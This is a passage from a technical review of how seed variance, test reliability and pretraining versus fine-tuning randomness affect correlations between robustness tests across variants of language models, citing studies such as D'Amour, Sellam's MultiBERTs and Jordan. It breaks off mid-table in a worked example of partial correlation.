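The effect on two robustness tests is even larger. If each test correlates with accuracy at 0.9 in the broad set and the tests are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at 0.81 in that set and at 0.01 among the variants.

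This correlation really is close to zero for the variants in question, rather than hidden by noise, so neither a longer test nor more variants of the same kind would raise it. The narrow range of accuracies doesn't make the result wrong for a team choosing among near-equals, but it is a reason not to extend the result to models with very different accuracies.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can still differ widely in robustness. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned several language models ten times each. MNLI accuracy hardly changed, but scores differed between seeds by as much as ten points on the numerical reasoning test and by about four on HANS. Scores varied enough that a shared cause other than accuracy could have produced a visible correlation between the two tests.

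Including failed runs to widen the range of scores would be a mistake. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, studied runs of the large BERT that were no more accurate than always giving the most common answer. Such runs would score badly on almost any test, so including a few would produce a high Pearson correlation that is useless for choosing among the runs that worked.

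Mosbach and colleagues traced the failures to vanishing gradients, meaning that the gradients used to update the lower layers were close to zero. When they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples but kept the original number of training steps, only one run failed, which is evidence against the earlier explanation that small training sets cause the failures. Fine-tuning became much more stable with smaller updates at the start of training, or with longer training at a lower learning rate. Successful runs with almost the same training loss still differed in held-out accuracy, and a correlation study should use those differences.

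### How noise weakens a correlation

An observed score is partly luck. Think of it as a true score, the accuracy a variant would have on an unlimited supply of similar examples, plus noise from the particular examples in the test. The reliability of the test is the share of the variance between variants that comes from their true scores. If the noise on two tests is independent, it adds nothing to the covariance of their scores but increases the standard deviation of both, so

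observed r = true r × √(reliability A × reliability B)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between their scores gives an observed correlation of 0.3, and even a perfect true correlation gives 0.5.

The noise in two scores is sometimes correlated. The spelling error test reuses MNLI's sentence pairs, and a variant that gets a pair right by chance will often get the misspelled copy right too, which would raise the correlation between the two scores. This can't fully explain why the spelling tests have the highest correlations with accuracy on the matched MNLI set, because the version made from the mismatched set shares no pairs with the matched set and correlates just as strongly.

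Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question. An unusually hard set of questions lowers every variant's score without changing their order. Only questions on which two variants differ can change which one scores higher. McCoy and colleagues' BERT variants gave different labels on 6.9% of the matched MNLI set on average, so the standard error of the difference between two variants' scores is at most about 0.27 points. It would be about 0.52 points if each variant had answered its own set of 9,815 questions. Even 0.27 points is large when the best and worst of 100 variants are only 1.2 points apart.

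Wang also points out that repeated runs of a fixed test use the same questions, so they never directly show how much the choice of questions matters. Researchers have to infer that from the results on individual examples.

### Independent flips and examples that move together

Zhou and colleagues did this for ten fine-tunings of the smaller BERT, trained on MNLI combined with SNLI, an older natural language inference dataset. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run labels example i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy is the average of all N values, and its variance across seeds splits into two parts:

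Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The variance term covers examples that flip between right and wrong independently, and these flips mostly cancel out over a long test. The covariance term covers examples that tend to flip together, and their flips don't cancel out.

HANS, for instance, has 30,000 examples, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. If a variant's result on each example were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of its accuracy would be about 0.3 points. If the examples from each template were always all right or all wrong together, there would be only 30 independent tosses, and the standard deviation would be about 9 points.

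Zhou and colleagues found clear blocks of HANS examples whose correctness was correlated across models, and the blocks matched the templates used to generate the examples. Sentences from one template share a structure and a small vocabulary, so a model that gets one right tends to get the rest right. MNLI's examples come from many writers and genres, and the correlations among them were uniformly low.

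The effect can also occur between examples from different templates. In one HANS example, the model must decide whether "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" implies that the author encouraged the lawyer, which it does. In another, it must decide whether "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" implies that the senators supported the manager, which it doesn't. Five runs got both examples right and the other five got both wrong, so the covariance between the two was 0.278, the highest value possible with ten runs.

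Results on EQUATE, a collection of tests about quantities, suggest that the artificial construction matters more than the subject. On its examples from real sources, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.66 points, close to the 0.59 that independent flips alone would have produced. On its synthetic examples, the standard deviation was 3.47 points, compared with 0.31 from independent flips alone.

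### Estimated reliability of each test

The same figures give a rough estimate of each test's reliability, which Zhou and colleagues did not calculate. Reliability is one minus the share of the variance that comes from independent flips. For the matched MNLI set, it is 1 − (0.18/0.24)², or 0.44.

| Test | Examples | Standard deviation across seeds | Due to independent flips | Estimated reliability |
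|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 9,832 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Spelling error | 8,243 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Antonym | 1,561 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Length mismatch | 9,815 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 9,815 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Word overlap | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Numerical reasoning | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | above 0.99 |

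Ten seeds are too few to estimate the lower reliabilities precisely. Given the uncertainty in the standard deviation, the reliability of the matched MNLI set could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8. On SNLI, the estimated contribution of independent flips (0.13) is larger than the total (0.11), which is impossible for the true values and shows how rough the estimates are. The estimates for HANS and numerical reasoning are much more certain, because both reliabilities would be at least 0.98 even if the true standard deviations were at the bottom of their 95% intervals.

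Noise can therefore weaken the correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS, but it barely affects the one between HANS and numerical reasoning. For MNLI and HANS, the formula multiplies the true correlation by about 0.66. The observed correlation of 0.07 in the BERT matrix would correspond to a true one of about 0.11, and the top of its 95% interval, 0.27, to about 0.41, so a moderate relationship is still possible. For HANS and numerical reasoning, the multiplier is 0.99, and the observed correlation of zero stays at zero after correction.

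Noise may also explain the oddly low correlation of 0.11 between accuracy on the matched and mismatched MNLI sets. The reliabilities of these accuracies are 0.44 and 0.19, so they would correlate at only 0.29 even if both sets tested exactly the same ability.

These corrections are approximate, partly because the matrix uses a larger BERT with five different pretrainings. The two versions of the spelling test in the matrix correlate at 0.8, which couldn't happen if each had a reliability of 0.38. The spelling scores in the matrix probably have more real variation than those from Zhou and colleagues' ten runs because the base models differ.

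Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports the high estimate for numerical reasoning. They used 80% of the test to choose the best checkpoint from each run, then measured accuracy on the other 20%. Average accuracy on that 20% was 48.2%, compared with 41.1% when they chose checkpoints by MNLI accuracy, so checkpoints chosen for their scores on one part of the test also did better on the rest.

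High reliability here only means that new sentences from the same templates would rank the variants the same way. Sentences from thirty new templates for the same shortcuts might rank them differently. HANS could measure precisely how a variant handles the HANS templates and still be a poor guide to how much the variant relies on word overlap in general. This is one reason HANS and the antonym test might not correlate even if both depend partly on a shared weakness. Generating more sentences from the same templates wouldn't help, but writing more varied ones might, and Zhou and colleagues recommend tests with more diverse wording and grammar.

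### Real differences between training runs

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, turned a very similar calculation into an unbiased estimate of the real variance between runs, meaning the variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of examples:

real variance = [n/(n − 1)] × [Var(accuracy) − (1/n²) Σ Var(Cᵢ)]

Here n is the number of test examples. The second pair of brackets contains Zhou and colleagues' covariance term, and the factor in front is almost exactly 1 for a long test. The result equals the average covariance between two different examples. If runs that get one example right are no more likely to get another right, no run is really better than any other.

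Jordan applied the formula to several kinds of model. The reliabilities in the table follow from the two standard deviations.

| Model and test | Runs | Observed standard deviation | Real standard deviation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.15% | 0.033% | 0.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.118% | 0.034% | 0.08 |
| BERT-base, MRPC | 1,000 | 0.80% | 0.21% | 0.07 |
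| BERT-large, MRPC | 1,000 | 2.24% | 2.08% | 0.86 |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, the best seeds reached over 95% accuracy against an average of 94.42%. Jordan split the test set in half to see whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the best run was no better than average. This result depends on thorough training. After 4 passes through the data instead of 64, most of the variation between runs was real, with a real standard deviation of 0.52% against an observed 0.56%.

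MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. It has only 1,725 test examples, and nearly all the variation in BERT-base's scores was noise. The 15% of seeds that did best on the validation set beat the average on the test set by just 0.09 points. BERT-large's runs really differed, but its fine-tuning sometimes fails, and Jordan saw its accuracy vary by more than 15 points. The high reliability of its scores may mostly reflect the gap between failed and successful runs.

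Jordan also tested the 1,000 ImageNet classifiers on four other image sets. The real standard deviation was 0.071% on ImageNet-V2 (collected to match the original), 0.179% on ObjectNet, 0.181% on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of objects) and 0.257% on ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). The real variance on ImageNet-Sketch was about 57 times as large as on ImageNet, so the differences between runs on drawings don't come only from having too few test images or an unlucky selection of them.

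### Correlations across 1,000 image classifiers

In an appendix, Jordan also reports how the five image sets correlate. With 1,000 runs, the correlation between two unrelated tests would rarely fall outside ±0.06 by chance, so sample size is no longer a serious problem.

The strongest correlation was about 0.37 (R² = 0.14), between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Both sets contain many sketch-like images, which Jordan suggests is the reason. For each of the other nine pairs, R² was below 0.01, so the correlation was smaller than 0.1. Between ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, R² was 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero.

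Noise can't account for that last result. Even if each of the two tests had a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation of about 0.03 would correspond to a true one of about 0.06. A run that is good at recognising drawings is hardly more likely than another to be good at recognising objects in odd positions.

The correlations with ordinary ImageNet accuracy are less clear because that score has a reliability of just 0.08. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both had small but statistically significant correlations with it. An observed correlation just under 0.1 could correspond to a true correlation of about 0.35, even if the score on the unfamiliar images contained no noise. As with MNLI and HANS, ordinary accuracy may be more closely related to robustness than it appears, but the differences in ordinary accuracy between variants are too small to measure, so they don't help in choosing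 a variant.

Jordan trained each classifier from scratch, so these aren't correlations among variants of one base model. They do show that weak correlations between robustness tests can persist when the sample is large and the tests measure real differences. Jordan notes that the results fit a theory in which pretraining makes a model's behaviour on very unfamiliar data depend less on its random starting point. If the theory is right, variants of one base model might differ less on drawings than these classifiers do, and noise would make up a larger share of their scores.

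### Seed variation and sampling error in newer models

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and put the spread between seeds at about twice the usual error bar. That error bar reflects only which questions are in the test, and it was ±3.4 points for the 1,000 questions used. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The low score may not reflect reasoning alone, because the run that scored 68.7 failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

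The researchers wanted to compare training recipes, so variation between seeds was noise to them, and it was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the training data. A team choosing among finished variants wants to measure that variation, so a test ranks the variants more reliably when the spread between seeds is large compared with sampling error. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the figures imply a reliability of about 0.84, or about 0.43 if the true standard deviation is at the bottom of its interval.

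Newer language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so unlike with BERT, the same weights can get a different score on every attempt. *Projected Distillation* (2026) found that this mattered less than the training seed, the dominant source of variation. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the two were about equally important. Three training runs of one method had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Repeated scoring of fixed models gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 competition problems and 0.7 to 1.2 on a set of 30, even though each score averaged 32 answers per problem. A single ranking of those runs would therefore mostly reflect chance.

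Averaging more answers per question can reduce the noise from randomness in the answers, but not the noise from having too few questions. Wang found that randomness in the answers was usually the larger source of noise in comparisons between language models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the answers, so averaging would help a great deal.

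If more examples are available, a very large test removes most of the sampling error. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) scored fine-tuned language models on 600,000 reviews, enough to treat the remaining variation as real differences between models. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) instead estimates the noise and subtracts it, for the loss of small language models trained with different seeds. The team could do the same for its twenty variants if it keeps their results on every example, not just the totals.

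## Repeating the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning one base model many times measures the effect of the fine-tuning seed but not of the pretraining seed. If all twenty of the team's variants handle misspelled words badly, the cause may be the fine-tuning data, the model's design, or the random choices in their shared pretraining run. To measure the effect of those random choices, researchers use a crossed design, in which they repeat the pretraining several times, changing only the seed, and fine-tune each resulting base model several times.

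### How the covariance splits

In a crossed design, a variant can score above the overall average for two reasons: its base model is better than the other base models, or it is better than the other variants of its own base model. The covariance between two tests splits the same way. If every base model has the same number of variants,

Cov(x, y) = Cov(x̄_b, ȳ_b) + average over b of Cov_b(x, y)

Here x̄_b and ȳ_b are the average scores of base model b's variants on the two tests, and Cov_b is the covariance of the two scores across those variants. The first term is the between-base part and the second is the within-base part.

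Suppose three base models have these average scores:

| Base model | Test A | Test B | Test B, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 40 |

The variants' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points around their base model's average on each test, and these deviations are uncorrelated between the tests. The averages have a variance of (10² + 0² + 10²)/3, or 66.7, on each test and a covariance of 66.7 between tests. The variation among variants adds 4 to each variance and nothing to the covariance, so the pooled correlation is 66.7/70.7, or 0.94, while the within-base correlation is zero. If test B's averages are reversed across the base models, the pooled correlation becomes −0.94 and the within-base correlation stays at zero.

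The correlation of 0.94 is relevant only to someone choosing a base model, and even then is weak evidence, because three base models will fall in the same order on two unrelated tests one time in six by chance.

The pooled correlation is a weighted sum of the other two:

pooled r = between-base r × √(p_A p_B) + within-base r × √[(1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)]

where p_A and p_B are the shares of the variance on each test that come from differences between base models. Both shares are 0.94 in the example, so the variants hardly count. If the variants of each base model ranked in exactly opposite orders on the two tests, the pooled correlation would still be 0.89.

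An average over five fine-tunings still contains a fifth of the fine-tuning variance, so base models will seem to differ a little even if the pretraining seed has no effect. Researchers have to subtract that fifth to estimate the between-base variance, and make the same correction to the covariance.

### Five pretrainings of BERT

D'Amour and colleagues' 100 variants of the large BERT, with 20 from each of five pretrainings, form a crossed design. For each test they report an F statistic:

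F = 20 × variance of the base models' averages / average variance within a base model

If the pretraining seed made no difference, F would be around 1. (Two captions in the paper invert the ratio, but the text and the p-values use it as given here.) The pretraining seed accounts for roughly (F − 1)/(F + 19) of the variance, a share the researchers did not calculate. Where a test has two versions, the table uses the matched one.

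| Test | F | Estimated share from the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 1.71 | 3% |
| Length mismatch | 4.83 | 16% |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% |
| Word overlap | 9.99 | 31% |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 36% |
| Antonym | 15.46 | 42% |
| Negation | 19.62 | 48% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 20.18 | 49% |
| Spelling error | 25.11 | 55% |

A team unhappy with its HANS score could reasonably fine-tune again with a new seed and hope for a better result. For spelling errors, though, about half of the chance variation in scores comes from the base model, and fine-tuning with new seeds won't change that half.

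The pretraining seed accounts for almost none of the variance on the MNLI set whose genres appear in the fine-tuning data, but about half of it on the set with other genres. Fine-tuning may even out the differences between base models only on the kind of text it covers.

All these shares are rough because there are only five base models. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 67% for HANS and from about 28% to 91% for spelling errors. A between-base correlation is even less certain. With five averages per test, two unrelated tests can easily have a correlation anywhere between −0.88 and 0.88. The experiment therefore shows that base models differ on most of the tests, but not whether the same base models do better on all of them.

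D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the five base models to work out which person a pronoun refers to, then measured how far each variant relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The pretraining seed affected both ordinary accuracy (F = 48.98) and reliance on stereotypes (F = 7.91). Across the 100 variants, the two scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.08, which the researchers take as a sign that the seed affects accuracy and stereotyping independently. That may be right, but most of the variance in accuracy lies between the five base models, so the correlation rests on far fewer than 100 independent cases.

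Base models differ before any fine-tuning. The researchers ran the five BERTs on StereoSet, a test in which a model scores three completions of a text. One fits a stereotype, one goes against it and one makes no sense. The overall score is higher when a model rejects the nonsense and doesn't favour the stereotype. The five BERTs, identical except for the seed, spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, which included BERTs, GPT-2s and an XLNet of various sizes. The five differed more in how much they favoured stereotypes than in how well they rejected nonsense, which is close to what BERT learns to do in pretraining.

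### MultiBERTs and the Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues raised the number of pretrainings to 25, using the smaller BERT. With 25 base models, the correlation between two unrelated tests will usually fall within ±0.40. The models are public, so anyone who has the compute to fine-tune them can run a set of robustness tests and estimate a between-base correlation.

The researchers fine-tuned each base model five times on MNLI and compared the labels given by pairs of variants. Two variants of the same base model agreed on 93.6% of ordinary MNLI examples, and two variants of different base models agreed on 90.1%. On the HANS examples where the shortcut fails, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Changing the base model raises the number of disagreements by about 55% on both tests, although Sellam and colleagues stress that the gap in percentage points is wider on HANS. Accuracy on those HANS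 examples varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

Their main experiment was about gender bias, again in resolving pronouns. The test, Winogender, has 720 sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between how strongly a model links each occupation with women and the share of its workers who are women, so a score near zero is good. They tested whether randomly swapping "he" and "she" in the pretraining data would lower the score. They gave each of the 25 base models some extra pretraining on swapped text, and also pretrained 25 new models on swapped text from the start.

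The original base models had bias scores anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who compared one ordinary BERT with one treated BERT could have found almost any effect, including a harmful one. To get a trustworthy answer, Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap, which treats both the pretraining seeds and the test examples as random samples:

1. Draw 25 base models at random from the 25, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
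2. Draw test examples in the same way, as many as the test contains. For the bias score, the researchers drew the 60 occupations.
3. Compute the average score of the drawn models on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 results shows how uncertain the original average is.

If a base model has several fine-tuning runs, the method averages over them and draws the base model as a unit. The researchers use the same draws for each base model and its treated version, so comparing the two cancels much of the random variation they share.

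Extra pretraining on swapped text lowered the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.26, and the score rose in only about one resampling draw in 1,000. Pretraining on swapped text from the start lowered it further, to 0.19, but this additional improvement could have been chance (p = 0.13). Resampling only the seeds would have given p = 0.005 and led the researchers to report an effect that data from 60 occupations can't support. Resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053.

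A correlation between robustness tests must also account for the fact that variants of one base model aren't independent cases. Drawing whole base models does this. Because the method averages over the fine-tunings, it would give an interval for the between-base correlation but not for the within-base correlation. Sellam and colleagues have proved that the method works for scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy, and they expect it to work for many other measures.

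The pretraining seed probably matters more in the gender experiment than it would in ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers froze BERT's weights and trained only a small classifier on top, so a bias in the base model had little chance of changing. The base models' average bias scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the 0.05 expected if the runs had been put into groups of five at random.

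### Single examples and larger models

One crossed experiment seems to point the other way. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERTs of five sizes, ten times each, and fine-tuned every base model five times. They then split the variance in whether a model gets a single example right:

pretraining variance = Var_P[E_F(c)]

fine-tuning variance = E_P[Var_F(c)]

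Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, E_F and Var_F are the average and variance over fine-tuning seeds, and E_P and Var_P are the same over pretraining seeds. For the largest BERT, the pretraining variance averaged 0.007 over ordinary MNLI examples, and the fine-tuning variance averaged 0.043. Across model sizes and tasks, the fine-tuning variance was two to eight times the pretraining variance.

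This is consistent with the large shares for spelling or negation, because most changes to single examples cancel out in a total score. Zhong and colleagues found that the variance of a single answer was about 1,000 times the variance of overall accuracy. Changing the fine-tuning seed might make 400 wrong answers right and 390 right answers wrong, a net gain of 10. Changing the pretraining seed might flip only 200 answers but change the score more, because nearly all of them flip in the same direction. Zhong and colleagues also used only ordinary test data, where the F statistic for the large BERT also suggests that pretraining plays a small role.

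The pretraining seed mattered less in the larger models. On MNLI it accounted for 32% of the seed variance in the smallest BERT and 14% in the largest. If that trend continued, base models of today's sizes would differ little from seed to seed, but there is little evidence for models above 340 million weights because few people can afford to pretrain a large model ten times.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest public set of repeated pretrainings for models that generate text, with ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same for all ten seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size whose training loss had spiked. But two pretrainings agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The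 models reached similar totals while getting different questions right, even without any fine-tuning.

The seed can determine whether a base model learns some abilities at all. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave the same Pythia models a sequence of digits that starts to repeat and checked whether they continued it correctly. Some seeds never learned to do this at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at 160 million and 410 million weights, though at different points in training. The ability appeared suddenly, when a few attention heads learned to attend to the right earlier digits. Copying those attention patterns into a checkpoint from just before the ability appeared produced most of it.

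*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes the same kind of split in small models that learn addition. On sums longer than those in training, the models fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, depending on the seed.

When scores form two clumps like this, a between-base correlation mostly reflects whether the same base models score in the upper clump on both tests. The correlation can also vanish as models get larger. If every large model has an ability that only half of the small ones have, a test of that ability no longer separates the large models, so a correlation measured on small models can't be used to predict the correlation among large ones.

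### 278 pretrainings of a small model

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* reports the largest experiment of this kind, which sacrificed realism to allow more pretraining runs. A tiny six-layer network was pretrained 278 times on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, for example that the distance between city 6400 and city 8995 is 728. The training text never includes a city's position on the map, so the network has to infer the layout from these facts.

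The researchers then fine-tuned each network to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities are either all in the Americas or all outside them. The robustness test mixes cities from the two groups. An answer within 10 degrees counts as correct, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10.

All 278 networks finished pretraining with losses within a 5% band, and the median network got 89% of ordinary fine-tuning questions right. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, with most networks at the bottom of that range. Only 62 scored above 0.205, the researchers' threshold for saying that a network had generalised across the groups, and only three reached 0.40. These are each network's highest scores at any point in fine-tuning, so they slightly overstate performance.

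Pretraining loss was a poor way to identify the networks that generalised well. It correlated with generalisation at −0.41, but the 27 networks with the lowest loss included only two of the best 15. Even when 266 of the networks were compared when each first reached the same loss, their generalisation scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

To compare pretraining luck with fine-tuning luck, the researchers fine-tuned some of the networks repeatedly. In the seven networks with 14 fine-tunings each, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance. That figure is inflated because they had picked the seven to cover the full range from bad to excellent. In a random sample of 43 networks with ten fine-tunings each, the share was 73.6%. The lower figure is the better estimate for a team that hasn't chosen its base model for its score, and it is still well above any of the shares estimated for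 BERT.

A pretraining seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data, and the seeds that did well turned out to do so because of the combination rather than either part alone. The researchers took ten seeds and pretrained a network for every pairing of one seed's starting weights with another's data order. A seed's original performance was almost uncorrelated with how well its starting weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02).

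The researchers suspected that the difference came from the internal map of the cities that each network forms during pretraining. They first tested whether a good map would be enough by feeding the true coordinates into the network throughout training, and generalisation rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, it stayed at 0.17.

Next they tried to move a good map from one network to another. They took a network that generalised well, the teacher, and one that didn't, the recipient, and gave the recipient more training on the pretraining text with an extra penalty:

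penalty = ‖h₅(x; recipient) − h₅(x; teacher)‖²

Here h₅(x) is the network's internal activity after the fifth layer when given text x. The penalty pulls the recipient's map towards the teacher's. The researchers applied it while fine-tuning the recipient, still using only questions from within one group. Two recipients that had scored below 0.10 rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When the researchers instead trained the recipients to copy the teacher's outputs, their predictions became more like the teacher's, but generalisation stayed at 0.07. Pulling a recipient towards its own original map didn't help either.

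This is good evidence that the internal map can cause better generalisation, but weaker evidence that the map explains why the 278 networks ranked as they did. The recipients stayed well below the best networks' scores, and most of the gain disappeared when the researchers switched the penalty off for fine-tuning. A bigger problem is that, in a comparison of 29 teachers, those that helped most were the ones that generalised best when a similar penalty kept their own maps from changing quickly, not the ones that had generalised best after ordinary fine-tuning (the correlation with the latter was −0.21). The researchers' explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning can damage a good map. If so, a base model's rank depends partly on the fine-tuning method, and "the best base model" isn't well defined until that method is fixed.

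They repeated the transfer with the Pythia models, using invented facts about which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. To name the person's country in the test, a model has to combine the two facts. Among the ten 160-million-weight models, ordinary fine-tuning gave scores from 0.21 to 0.32. Pulling the worst one towards a strong one raised its score from 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 when the penalty pulled it towards its own original state. At 410 million weights the transfer also worked, but only in deep layers and with a light penalty, after an earlier attempt with other settings had failed. One of the two teachers at that size had scored just 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, the lowest of the ten seeds. The researchers measured those ranges with a single fine-tuning seed, so the Pythia results can't confirm that pretraining luck outweighs fine-tuning luck in a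 language model.

The experiment also has only one robustness measure per task, so it can't show whether a base model that happens to do well on one test also does well on others. The closest evidence is a breakdown of the mixed questions into four kinds, according to which of the cities are in the Americas. The better groups of networks did better on all four. But the researchers had sorted the networks by their average over those four kinds, so some agreement was inevitable. The same joined-up map would also help with all four.

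### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

A team that dislikes how its variants behave could change the base model or the fine-tuning data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compares how the two affect cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have catalogued in people. In anchoring, for example, a model asked how much of a budget to allocate may give a higher figure if the question first mentions 74%. The bias score is the difference between the model's answers with and without the misleading element, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

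The researchers took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, one previously used to fine-tune each model. They fine-tuned both models on both datasets with three seeds, which gives 12 variants, and measured 32 biases in each. They treated each variant's 32 scores as a profile and checked which variants had similar profiles. This differs from correlating tests, because two variants can have similar profiles even if, across variants, a strong anchoring effect doesn't predict any other bias.

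Variants with the same base model had more similar profiles than variants with the same fine-tuning data. The average distance between two profiles was 11% smaller within a base model than between base models, but only 4% smaller within a dataset than between datasets. On a measure of how well the variants separate into groups, from 0 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by data 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. The ordering is clear enough, but 0.10 is weak separation, and much of each profile comes from neither factor. Even after averaging over three seeds, the variants' bias scores correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with the scores of the developers' own versions, which were fine-tuned on the same data.

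The result also depends on which base models and fine-tuning datasets the researchers compared. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and pretraining data as well as in seed, while both datasets teach a model to follow general instructions. Two base models that differed only in seed would presumably have had more similar profiles, and a dataset written to counter anchoring might have changed those profiles more. To save computing power, the researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, which could have limited how much fine-tuning changed the models. This limitation seems minor, because they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full.

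## Following several tests through one fine-tuning run

Base models from different developers differ in size, design and pretraining data, so it is hard to tell why their scores agree or disagree. One way to avoid this problem is to save checkpoints throughout a single fine-tuning run and score each one on several tests. The checkpoints share a base model, a recipe and a seed, and differ only in how long they have trained. If two tests measure the same weakness, their scores should rise and fall at the same points in the run.

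The team also has to decide which checkpoint to keep from each run. Teams usually keep the one with the best in-distribution score, which is a good choice for other tests only if their scores peak at about the same time.

### Correlations over 117 checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues saved 117 checkpoints in each of ten runs, one every 500 steps. For each pair of tests, they computed the Spearman correlation across the checkpoints within each run and averaged the results over the ten runs. The correlations among the matched MNLI, mismatched MNLI and SNLI sets were all above 0.95. Most other pairs had low correlations, especially when one test was word overlap or numerical reasoning and the other was MNLI or SNLI.

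The correlation of over 0.95 between the two MNLI sets during a run is compatible with the 0.11 that D'Amour and colleagues found across finished variants. As the model learns the task, its accuracy rises on both sets. Finished variants have all learned the task, and their accuracies are nearly equal on each set. A high correlation over training therefore doesn't mean that the best finished variant on one set will be the best on the other.

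The low correlations are more surprising because learning the task should raise all the scores together. Accuracy on MNLI and SNLI changed smoothly, but numerical reasoning scores could differ widely between neighbouring checkpoints.

Choosing checkpoints by their score on part of a robustness test, instead of by MNLI accuracy, added seven points on numerical reasoning and also helped on some other tests. Accuracy on the held-back part of the test rose from 59.9% to 66.0% for word overlap, from 62.9% to 67.2% for antonyms and from 61.6% to 64.3% for HANS. For spelling errors and length mismatch, it changed by 0.2 points or less. The team would most like to know how a checkpoint chosen for its HANS score did on the other tests, but Zhou and colleagues didn't report this.

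### Partial correlation

Boglioni and colleagues use partial correlation to remove the effect of the model's general progress on the task. They compute it in four steps:

1. At each checkpoint t, record the in-distribution score Iₜ and the scores Aₜ and Bₜ on two robustness tests.
2. Fit a curve f that predicts A from I, and another curve g that predicts B from I.
3. Compute the residuals, Aₜ − f(Iₜ) and Bₜ − g(Iₜ), which measure how far the checkpoint is above or below its predicted score on each test.
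4. Compute Pearson's correlation between the two sets of residuals.

A residual resembles effective robustness, except that the trend comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of a collection of other models.

If f and g are straight lines, the partial correlation depends only on the three ordinary correlations. Rescale each score to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best line then predicts A as r_AI × I, where r_AI is the correlation between A and I, and the residual is A − r_AI I. The residual for B is B − r_BI I. Multiplying the two residuals and averaging over checkpoints gives their covariance:

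r_AB − r_AI r_BI − r_AI r_BI + r_AI r_BI = r_AB − r_AI r_BI

The variances of the residuals are 1 − r_AI² and 1 − r_BI², so

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AI r_BI) / √[(1 − r_AI²)(1 − r_BI²)]

For example, suppose a run has five checkpoints with these scores:

| Checkpoint | In-distribution | Test A | Predicted A | Residual A | Test B | Predicted B | Residual B |
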